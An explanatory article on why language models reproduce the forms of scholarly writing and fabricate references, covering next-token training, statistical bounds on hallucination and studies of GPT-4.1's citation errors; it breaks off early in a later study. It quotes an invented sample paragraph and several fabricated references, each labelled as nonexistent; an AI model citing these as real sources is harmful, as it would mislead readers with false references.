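# How language models reproduce the forms of scholarly writing: citations, hedges and arguments

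## Text prediction, written conventions and the things they refer to

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it, piece by piece, from patterns in a very large body of existing writing. Some of that writing is scholarly, and these programs easily produce references, careful qualifications, reported results and complaints about gaps in earlier research. When a scholar writes these things, each normally refers to something outside the text. The made-up paragraph below contains these usual elements.

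> Shallow northern lakes bury more carbon than earlier inventories assumed. Harwell and Messina (2016) measured a burial rate of 41 grams per square metre per year in twelve such lakes, which suggests that lake sediments may offset part of the carbon that nearby peat releases. No study has yet examined whether the rate holds in lakes that freeze to the bed.

"Harwell and Messina (2016)" should refer to a paper that two people with those names published in that year and that a library could supply. The 41 grams should refer to a measurement, which means somebody drilled sediment cores, dated the layers and weighed the carbon in them. "Suggests" and "may" should reflect a degree of doubt, since twelve lakes are weak evidence for a claim about lake sediments in general. The last sentence should refer to an absence of earlier studies, which the writer can't cite and can only report after searching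 and finding none. In this case the paper doesn't exist, nobody drilled any cores and nobody searched for earlier studies, but the paragraph reads no worse for it.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "ing", or punctuation marks. Given a string of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of "The capital of Germany is", after which the model should put the highest probability on "Berlin", much less on "Bonn" and much less again on "Paris". *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens in a worked example. An even spread over that many tokens would give each one a probability of 0.00003125.

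The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication. For a text of $K$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_K$,

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}),$$

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. So the probability of "41" in the sample paragraph already takes account of the words "measured a burial rate of", and of the lakes, and of the two surnames.

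Training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) so that the text in the training collection, the corpus, becomes as probable as possible. The quantity that training minimises is the average negative log probability of the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}).$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a token to which the model gave probability 0.5, 4.6 for a token at 0.01, and about 10.4 for every token if the model spreads probability evenly over 32,000 tokens. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the data, so training on single tokens also moves the model's distribution over whole texts towards that of the corpus. The formula uses only the tokens of the corpus and the model's probabilities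 for them. If the corpus contained the sample paragraph, training would raise the probability of "Messina" after "Harwell and" just as it would for a real paper.

The lowest possible loss has a simple description, which Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, takes as a starting point. For a model flexible enough to represent any function, the minimum is the corpus's own table of frequencies:

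$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{context followed by that token})}{\text{count}(\text{context})}.$$

If "et al." occurred a million times in the training data and an opening bracket followed it 600,000 times, the best prediction would give the bracket a probability of 0.6 in that context. Izzo compared a table of such frequencies with the predictions of the Pythia models, a family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data. On a sample that balanced short and long, rare and frequent contexts, the predictions matched the table almost perfectly for 20% of the contexts. Agreement varied widely for the rest, with some predictions deviating completely, but it generally grew with model size and training.

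The Pythia models are small by present standards, so the 20% is a poor guide to current systems. But the table could not account for all of a model's predictions at any model size, because a context of 20 tokens or more usually occurs only once in the corpus, if at all. The table has no entry for a context that never occurred, so the model has to predict from what it has generalised from other contexts. The exact wording of the sample paragraph is presumably new, for example, but the first half still gives a model plenty of information for predicting the second.

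A trained model gives a probability for each possible next token. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the input, feeds the longer string back into the model and draws again, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature 1 they follow the model's probabilities unchanged, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output.

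In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai. They requested the day and month, and only if it was known. Three attempts gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three answers had the requested format, but the dates differed and none was in autumn, when Kalai's birthday falls.

### Fluent text, true and false

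The procedure is the same for "Berlin" and "15-06". The same weights produce the probabilities, and the same program draws from them. Researchers usually call the bad cases hallucinations, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines as content that is fluent and syntactically correct but factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence.

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o gave a title about boosting and online algorithms, at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek's model gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", at MIT in 2007. None gave the correct title or year (2001). All three answers would look plausible on a CV, and a reader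 who doesn't already know the correct answer can't tell from the wording which is more accurate.

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) calls transformers, the network design behind most current language models, "coherence engines" whose responses are fluent whether or not they are true. This seems a fair description of what next-token training directly rewards, but it can mislead as a description of the output. People mostly write about things that exist, so their word frequencies carry a good deal of information about the world, and a model can learn to get many facts right without being trained directly for truth. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) cites a 2003 finding by Keller and Lapata that probabilities from a large web corpus had a rank correlation of 0.6 with people's judgements of how plausible a word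 pair was, at least for frequent pairs. That correlation is moderate, and it concerns word pairs rather than whole claims.

The probability a language model assigns to a passage measures how likely the passage is to occur. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is not a test of grammar, since an ungrammatical sequence gets a small probability rather than zero. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) explains that a false continuation can be more probable than the true one when the correct fact is rare in the corpus or writers express it inconsistently.

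Kalai and colleagues think it is a mistake to blame these errors on word-by-word generation, in which a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with something. Human speakers also produce one word at a time, and the paper's statistical analysis applies to any model fitted to the distribution of language, whatever order it writes in.

### Base models and post-training

A model with only this training is called a base model. It is designed only to continue text, so after an exam question it may write an answer or the next exam question. To make the assistants that people use, developers train a base model further on example answers, ratings or rewards, in a later stage called post-training.

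*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data as well as the weights. The base model first trains on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including a new collection of academic PDFs converted to plain text. Shorter rounds follow on selected material (mathematics, code, question answering) and on long documents. The academic PDFs are used here too, and 22.3 million of them are longer than 8,000 tokens, so the model trains on a lot of scholarly prose at about article length. Post-training uses example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a reward.

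For the 7-billion-parameter version, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion in the middle rounds and 45 billion in post-training, so post-training accounts for less than 1% of the total. These figures suggest that most of the model's exposure to academic writing happens in pretraining. They don't measure influence, since a token of post-training may well change the model more than a token of web text.

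The two stages have also become less distinct. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into the middle rounds, before post-training begins, and many recent base models have probably trained on text that earlier assistants wrote. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, therefore value davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, because it is less likely to have been trained on such text.

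### Register and genre

A model picks up both what linguists call register and what they call genre from scholarly prose. Biber and Conrad's *Register, Genre, and Style* uses "register" for a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use, such as conversation or academic prose. The features that mark a register can appear in any sentence, and registers differ in how often they occur. Conversation and news reports both contain nouns and pronouns, but conversation has more pronouns and news has more nouns. A genre is a type of text with a recognised purpose and a conventional order of parts. The features that mark a genre may occur only once in a text, often at the beginning or the end, like the greeting in a letter.

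The dense noun phrases and cautious verbs in the sample paragraph are typical of the academic register. The sentence about what no study has examined is a convention of the research article as a genre, because introductions to research articles commonly claim such a gap.

A register is thus a set of frequencies that depends on the situation, and next-token training fits frequencies that depend on the preceding text. These are similar enough that a model's success at register is unsurprising. But Biber and Conrad treat the situation as more basic than the words, because people start to use "I" and "you" when they find themselves in a conversation. They illustrate the absurdity of the reverse with somebody at a computer who wants to produce a text with lots of pronouns and questions, and then has to look for someone to talk to. A language model is not far from that absurd case, since it can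 produce the verbs of measurement when there is no lake to measure.

An experiment by Milička and colleagues comes close to isolating this. They gave each model the first 500 words of texts from a corpus of contemporary British English and compared its continuations with the human ones on six dimensions of register, which summarise the frequencies of 67 grammatical features. Base models simply continued the text. Post-trained models tended to summarise it or answer questions in it, so the researchers told them to continue in the same style and added that the text "does not need to be factually correct". The base version of Llama 3.1 matched the human continuations best, differing from them about as much as the two halves of the human texts differed from each other. Post-training often made the match worse. In GPT-3.5, however, most of the drift on the first two dimensions was in fiction,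 and academic texts shifted relatively little.

So a model can continue a register even when facts are explicitly set aside. The experiment did not score whether the facts in those continuations were right. The test was also easy in one respect, because the prompt contained 500 words of the target style. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) make this objection to such designs. They gave seven open post-trained models only a description of the situation, with examples on other topics in some runs. For academic prose, the models wrote introductions to computational linguistics papers from the abstracts. Models imitate academic prose well enough for it to read as scholarship, but the study's output differed measurably from human text in all five registers, and larger models were not reliably closer.

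### Referents and tracking

A referent is the thing in the world that a piece of text points to. An expression can be clear without having one. For example, everyone understands "the largest integer", but no such number exists. The term extends fairly naturally to the rest of the sample paragraph, where the referents are a paper, a measurement, a degree of doubt and an absence of studies.

Tracking a referent is the harder notion. Text tracks a referent when it varies with whether the referent exists and what it is like, and not only with what usually appears in that position. This resembles a condition on knowledge that Robert Nozick proposed in 1981, that a true belief amounts to knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) quotes the condition, known as sensitivity, as "If p were false, S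 would not believe that p." A language model need not have beliefs for the comparison to hold, because its output can take the place of the belief.

An answer can be correct without tracking the fact it describes. A thermometer painted on a wall with its needle at 20 degrees is correct on a mild day. Similarly, a model that gave "01-01" as everyone's birthday would be correct for a fair number of people without tracking anyone's birthday.

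A researcher could test whether a model's output tracks the referent by changing the referent and keeping the surrounding text fixed. For example, the researcher might ask for the 2016 paper on lake carbon by a real pair of authors, and then for one by an invented pair with equally ordinary surnames. If the model produces an equally confident reference both times, its output depends only on the surrounding text. If it responds to the second request that no such paper is known, its output depends at least on whether the paper exists.

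A model has contact with lakes or libraries only through text in its corpus, the prompt, or the results of a search tool if it has one. Real papers appear in more text than nonexistent ones, and famous papers appear in a great deal. A model could therefore do well on famous papers just because their names are familiar, so a fair test has to compare cases in which the wording is about equally familiar and only the referent differs.

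Some parts of a paragraph like the sample depend on the things they refer to, while others depend only on the surrounding text. This can differ even from one character to the next. After "Harwell and Messina", an opening bracket and four digits are easy to predict from the habits of academic prose, but whether the digits should be 2016 or 2011 depends on the paper itself. The unit and topic narrow the burial rate to a sensible range, but the exact figure of 41 depends on the sediment cores. "May" would fit the sentence whether the evidence was strong or weak. The claim of a gap in the research would fit at the end of almost any introduction, even in a field where somebody has already done the study.

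## Why recurring forms are learned more reliably than single facts

The simplest explanation for the difference between the bracket and the digits inside it is how often a model meets each of them in training. The argument has four steps:

1. A convention of a genre appears in nearly every text of that genre.
2. Most particular facts appear in very few texts.
3. Next-token training rewards a model for learning something in proportion to how often that improves its predictions.
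4. So the model learns the convention well and the rare fact poorly.

The first two steps are claims about text, and few people would dispute them for academic writing. The third follows from the loss, which is an average over all the tokens in the corpus. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 reference entries that all give the authors, the year in brackets, the title and the journal, in that order. If a model raises the probability of the opening bracket after the authors' names from 0.5 to 0.99, its loss falls by 0.68 per entry, or about 6,800 in total. For a work that appears once, the model might start with its probability spread evenly over 30 plausible years. Raising the probability of the right year to 0.99 lowers the loss by 3.4, but only for that one entry. Learning the bracket therefore lowers the total loss about 2,000 times as much as learning that year.

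Frequency explains most of the difference, but not all of it. The years of all 2,000 single works are also worth about 6,800 together, so rare facts still count in the total loss. But the bracket is one pattern that every entry reinforces and that will also fit entry 10,001. The 2,000 years are separate facts, and learning one doesn't help with the next.

The model must also be able to represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", the model can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because the first word of the sentence is too far back. It errs at least half the time across the "she" and "he" versions of the sentence, however often the corpus repeats them. Current models can use much longer contexts, so this limitation rarely matters for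 the conventions of academic prose.

### The Good–Turing estimate

The 2,000 works that appear once can also be used to estimate how much the corpus leaves out. Suppose somebody draws one more entry from the same source. The probability that it belongs to a work outside the corpus is the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate, which Good published in 1953 and which goes back to Alan Turing, puts the missing mass at the share of entries that occur exactly once:

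$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{2{,}000}{10{,}000} = 20\%.$$

Exactly 2,000 of the 10,000 entries contain a work that appears in none of the others. So 20% of the entries are new relative to the rest, and the next entry should be new about as often.

The 20% is a share of future entries, not of works. The corpus may omit a much larger share of all existing works, since those it omits are mostly ones that people rarely cite. The same estimate gives zero for the template, because no template occurs only once.

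### The Kalai–Vempala bound

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) use this estimate to derive a lower limit on how often a model generates falsehoods. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday, which can't be worked out from other facts by a rule. It doesn't cover facts such as 17 being less than 252,395, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

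The result also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Kalai and Vempala consider a language model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear, on average, at that rate in naturally occurring text.

In the bibliography example, about 20% of future entries will be for works absent from the model's training data. A model that gave all its probability to the listed works would be overconfident, because they will make up only 80% of future entries. A calibrated model therefore leaves about 20% for unlisted combinations of author, year and title. It can't distinguish the real combinations from the nonexistent ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of the 20% goes to fabricated references.

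The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training set,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data (monofacts), and $n$ is the number of training documents. With 20% monofacts and 10,000 documents, the last term is 7 percentage points. The ratio of facts to possible hallucinations is negligible for references, so a perfectly calibrated model would fabricate at least 13% of the time.

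The proof makes several simplifying assumptions. The documents are independent draws from a source that never changes, each contains at most one fact, and none contains errors. There is no prompt, and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. Some of these assumptions favour the model, since a real corpus contains errors that a model can pick up. The most important assumption, called regularity, does not favour the model, because it requires every unseen statement to be equally likely to be true after training. If some pattern makes certain unseen statements more likely to be true, a model could do better than the bound, although a relaxed version of the theorem allows limited departures from regularity.

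The 20% in the bibliography example is an invented figure, and Kalai and Vempala expect the real one to be low. Authors list their papers on CVs and institutional pages, and indexes compete on completeness, so most publications should appear several times in a large corpus. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles", and suggest other causes, such as a model's limited capacity. This seriously limits how far the theorem can explain fabricated references. The frequency argument is less affected, because a reference that appears five times is still far rarer than the template. But that argument then depends on what models retain, including whether recall rises with citation counts.

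### Generation and classification

Kalai and colleagues reached a similar bound by another route in 2025, and extended it to prompts and to the answer "I don't know". They compare writing a valid text with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given text is valid. The test for the judge is half valid texts from the training distribution and half random errors. Any language model can act as the judge if one counts a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a threshold, set at one divided by the number of possible errors. They then prove that

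$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\text{err}$ is the rate at which the model generates errors, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the rate at which it misjudges validity, and $V$ and $E$ are the sets of valid texts and errors. The last term, $\delta$, compares how much probability the model and the training distribution give to texts above the threshold.

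In this test, a judge can learn to reject "Greatings" because the same spellings recur throughout the corpus. But it has to guess at a birthday that the corpus doesn't contain, because no pattern connects people with their birthdays. There are 364 wrong dates for every correct one, which makes $|V|/|E|$ small. If the judge is wrong nearly half the time, the bound on generated errors is close to 100%.

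The argument depends on $\delta$ being small after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that otherwise the model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold up or down together, which is an easy adjustment for training to find. A small $\delta$ is a weak kind of calibration, because it concerns a single threshold. They also point to OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. However, those results are for multiple-choice questions and provide little direct evidence about free text.

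For arbitrary facts, the theorem uses the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$. This is the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an actual answer rather than "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$. If a fifth of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should therefore get roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong. The size of the corpus matters a good deal here. For a billion examples, the first two corrections take about half a percentage point each from the 20%. For the 10,000 entries of the bibliography example, the second correction alone is 90 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

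Kalai and colleagues also prove that some efficient algorithm produces a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so errors on facts that recur are not statistically inevitable.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed successor in *Nature*, again argues that next-word pretraining creates statistical pressure towards such errors. But the proofs concern idealised corpora, and co-author Santosh Vempala called the work of Kalai and colleagues "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it.

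### Experiments with facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of monofacts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows the share of false records to be lower than the monofact share only if miscalibration makes up most of the difference, and miscalibration did rise with the monofact share.

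Next they fine-tuned four small transformers, from the T5 and GPT-2 families, on invented biographies, made by filling a few sentence templates with names, birth dates, employers and other details. The models made fewer false statements when their training sets had fewer monofacts. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40% and had little effect on accuracy at completing prompts. In the GPT-2 models, repetition helped only early in training, where it cut false statements by 8–10%.

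According to Miao and Kearns, repetition makes the model overconfident about the repeated examples, so it generates them more often and produces less of what it is uncertain about. This fits the theorem, in which a model's hallucination rate can fall below the monofact rate only if the model becomes miscalibrated. The models are tiny by current standards, and fine-tuning on templated biographies is very different from pretraining on the web. But the experiments vary the frequency of facts while keeping the form constant, which would be hard to do in a study of ordinary web text.

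### Sentence patterns from the training text

The most direct evidence about the form itself comes from grammatical patterns. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word in a model's output with its part of speech and looked for recurring sequences, which they call syntactic templates. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share the template determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun.

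They traced the templates of OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, to its public training data. From a random sample of 10 billion tokens, they collected the 50,000 most common sequences of six parts of speech. These included 75% of the templates in the model's output, against 34% of randomly chosen sequences that weren't templates. (The abstract gives 76% and 35%, and describes the second figure as a comparison with human-authored text.)

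The model learned these patterns early. At its first saved checkpoint, it had trained on 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Olmo 3 trains on. By then, its perplexity was about 200 on text that matched a template and about 500 on other text. A perplexity of 200 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 200 tokens.

The 75% is less striking than it looks, because templates are frequent sequences by definition, and sequences that are frequent in one large body of English tend to be frequent in another. Human writing would presumably show some of the same gap. In summaries of film reviews, 95% of model outputs contained at least one six-part template, against 38% of the human texts, so the models were considerably more repetitive than people. But in systematic reviews of medical evidence, a scholarly genre with strict conventions, the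 figures were 88% and 83%, so people repeated its patterns almost as much as models did.

In another test in the study, Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo-7B the openings of passages from its training data and compared its continuations with the originals. One passage reported the average asking rent for industrial property in a place called Peterson as $5.94 per square foot. The model reproduced the wording of the sentence but gave the rent as $13.92. It repeated that figure for a class of building in the next sentence, where the original had $5.63. Overall, the model reproduced 5.3% of the passages word for word and 6.4% with the same sequence of parts of speech. The difference consists of passages like this one, in which the model kept the grammar but changed numbers or substituted synonyms.

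### Sentence form as a cue to the fact

A model can also learn to rely on a sentence's form when it retrieves a fact. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 statements about pairs such as Paris and France. Each kind of relation (country, place of birth, genre and so on) had its own grammatical pattern. The wording was deliberately neutral, so a statement about a country said that one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another.

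The researchers then changed the sentences and measured how often the model still gave the right partner. These are the results for the largest post-trained model:

| Change to the sentence | Accuracy with the pattern trained for this relation | Accuracy with another relation's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
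| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Swapping in antonyms made almost no difference within the trained pattern, so the model paired Paris with France even when the sentence reversed the association. Moving the same pair into another relation's pattern cut accuracy by more than half. The paper opens with a model that answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but in this experiment the model usually failed on such sentences.

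The neutral wording makes the result harder to interpret. No verb or noun indicated which relation was meant, so the sentence pattern was almost the only clue the model had. The experiment shows that a model can tie a fact to a sentence pattern, but it is weaker evidence that models do so when the words themselves make the question clear.

Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models, without extra training, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a post. With synonyms substituted, the accuracy of OLMo-2-7B fell from 0.85 on patterns that suited the item to 0.48 on patterns that didn't, and GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36. Part of this drop comes from the method, because the researchers counted a pattern as unsuitable for an item when the model had already failed that item in the pattern's original wording, so it was likely to fail again with synonyms. They call the GPT-4o results speculative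 because OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the model trained on the relevant data. They tested no reasoning models.

### Generalisation beyond copied text

The frequency argument is compatible with models producing text that nobody has written before, despite the objection that it treats a model as a store of remembered strings. Much of the novelty in such text is in the wording. In one set of film summaries by OLMo-7B, the text was new, but 33 of its 35 templates occurred in the training data. If models learn frequent patterns more reliably, we would expect them to apply those patterns to new words.

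True statements that were absent from the training data are a better counterexample. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. Some proposals exactly matched test items that postdated the models' knowledge cutoffs, and training sets with more monofacts consistently led to more of these matches.

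Under Kalai and Vempala's regularity assumption, a model should hardly ever produce a true statement that it did not see in training, since all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and nearly all are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of statements that the training data makes plausible but does not confirm or rule out. If half the statements on the frontier are true, a model that draws from it should produce about one falsehood for every discovery.

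The objection holds for domains with structure, such as chemistry, but much less for references. Uzunoglu and colleagues use the 1977 publication date of *The Shining* as an example of an arbitrary fact, which a model has to learn from repetition because no rule determines it. References do have some structure, since a lake scientist usually writes about lakes, in a limited set of journals, with titles of a familiar kind. A model can use this structure to generate a plausible reference, but rarely to determine a real one, and a model that generalises better may simply fabricate more convincingly.

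### Declining to answer

Another objection, which is correct, is that a model need not guess at all. Despite the 2023 paper's title, its authors don't claim that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, and the bound doesn't apply to it because it is badly calibrated as a model of language. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

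The objection is weaker for base models. In the 2025 theorem, "I don't know" already counts as a valid answer, and the bound still holds because a calibrated model gives that answer about as often as it appears in the training text. Bibliographies don't contain entries saying that the source has been forgotten, so a model that predicts bibliographies well will almost never produce such an entry.

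Abstention has to come from a later stage. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, add it after training, using the model's confidence to decide whether to answer. Their method gives statistical guarantees on how often the system answers and how often its answers are right. In their experiments, 75% of the answers it gave were correct, which is useful for hard questions but would be a poor rate for a bibliography. The method also needs a confidence signal that separates what the model knows from what it doesn't. Tests that reward guessing discourage developers from using such a signal.

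### Correct recall from the same statistics

The same statistical process produces both correct and fabricated references, so calling a fabricated one "mere statistics" doesn't explain what is wrong with it. The frequency argument implies that models will recall a fact accurately if it appears often enough in their training data, and Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

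However, a model learns a statement more reliably the more often it recurs in the training text, and a common error can recur as often as a common fact. Kalai and colleagues list such errors among the causes of hallucination, alongside rare facts and inadequate models, because base models reproduce common misconceptions from their training data. If thousands of bibliographies copied the same wrong year for a famous paper, a model would learn that year about as reliably as it learns the brackets around it.

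## How a model puts together a bibliographic reference

A bibliographic reference is a record with a fixed set of fields, and a language model fills them in one after another. In an author-date style the authors come first, followed by the year, title, journal, volume and pages. With the tokens grouped by field, the probability of a whole reference is

$$p(\text{reference}) = p(\text{authors}) \times p(\text{year} \mid \text{authors}) \times p(\text{title} \mid \text{authors, year}) \times p(\text{journal} \mid \text{authors, year, title}) \times \cdots$$

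where every factor also depends on the request. For a famous paper, training has usually made the right entry by far the most probable one at each step. For an obscure paper, the probability spreads over many entries that would be plausible in that position, and sampling picks one. The next field then has to fit that choice, right or wrong. At no point does the calculation check that a single paper has all of these properties.

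### A false reference made of real parts

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) analyzes a reference that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote when asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The reference is correctly formatted, but the paper it cites doesn't exist.

| Field | What GPT-4.1 wrote | Closest real counterpart |
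|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, P., Raghunathan, B., Sciandra, R., & Sikora, J. | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, who co-wrote a 2007 paper on product preferences |
| Year | 2010 | None |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis", a 2005 paper by three other people |
| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal |
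| Volume and pages | 12(1), 1–10 | None |

Chitturi and Raghunathan have published together, so the first surname makes the second more likely. Both have the wrong initial here. The first four words of the title match the real one, and the rest is a phrase that would suit almost any business article. The volume is also about right, since volume 14 of the same journal contains an article from 2013. Niimi infers these origins from the resemblance. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.1's training data, so nobody outside the company can trace the parts directly.

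In *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a feature in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine a similar case from psychology. The reference credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health. Schleider has published on such interventions for teenagers, and Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider. The volume is plausible for the year, and so are the pages for the volume. The DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that should lead to one particular publication, begins like the journal's other DOIs but leads nowhere.

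Two errors from Niimi's main experiment show more directly how a later field depends on an earlier one. GPT-4.1 dated a paper on generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, to 2023 and put it in volume 66 of *Communications of the ACM*. The nearest real paper appeared in volume 63 in 2020, so volume 66 matches the incorrect date of 2023. The model also dated a 2022 journal article to 2023 and moved it to volume 36 of the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Volume 33 of those proceedings is from 2020, so volume 36 also matches 2023.

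### Recall and citation counts

In that experiment, Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. The model had no search access and had to return the fields in a fixed format without any explanation, but it could leave a field blank if unsure. Niimi then looked up all 100 references in Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had errors in some fields, and 17 matched no known paper.

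The earlier argument about frequency predicts that a model should recall a reference better the more often it appears in the training text. Niimi used citation counts as a stand-in for that frequency. For 81 of the 83 references to real papers, a program compared the generated record with the real one and gave a similarity score, with 1 for records that are practically identical. The best-fitting line was

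$$\text{similarity} \approx 0.129 + 0.088 \ln(\text{citations}).$$

The predicted score is 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for 1,000 and 0.94 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase adds about 0.2. Citation counts accounted for 56% of the variation in scores. A reference with a high score can still contain serious errors. One scored 0.80 although its co-authors, journal, volume and pages were all wrong.

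Niimi identifies two thresholds. The first, at about 90 citations, is the midpoint of a fitted S-shaped curve, which Niimi interprets as the start of a shift from improvising records to recalling them. The second, at 1,248, is the lowest citation count in a cluster of nearly perfect records. Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 reproduces papers above this level almost word for word. This seems too strong, because all four errors that Niimi examines in detail concern papers with more than 2,600 citations.

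References to more heavily cited papers also scored higher on average. Niimi gave each reference 2 points if it was completely correct, 1 if it was partly wrong and 0 if it matched nothing. The mean was 1.245 for references above the median of 818 citations and 0.725 for the rest. Part of this gap is automatic, since an invented paper has no citations and presumably falls in the lower group. If so, the averages imply that 12 of the 49 references in the upper group were completely correct, compared with 3 of the 34 real papers in the lower one. Most references in the upper group still had at least one error.

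Some errors in references to famous papers come from mixing the papers up. The false reference on adversarial networks lists Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors in the right order, but its title combines the name of their 2014 paper with a phrase typical of survey articles. Niimi compares this, only as an analogy, to models of associative memory, in which similar stored patterns can merge.

Among the 68 partly wrong references, titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as a paper's citations increased, while co-authors and journals were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations. Volumes and pages were unreliable even for well-known papers. A likely reason is that people mention a paper's title and first author in all sorts of text, whereas page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. The accuracy of the year was practically unrelated to citations (a correlation of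 0.04), and Niimi concludes that publication years "remain essentially unlearned".

### Accuracy by field and by citation style

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, ran a much larger test on nine openly available models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They requested 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles, producing about 12,000 references per model and 108,000 in all. A program checked each field against OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, and a model with web search reviewed the doubtful cases. Two experts agreed with 93% of the verdicts in a sample of 200.

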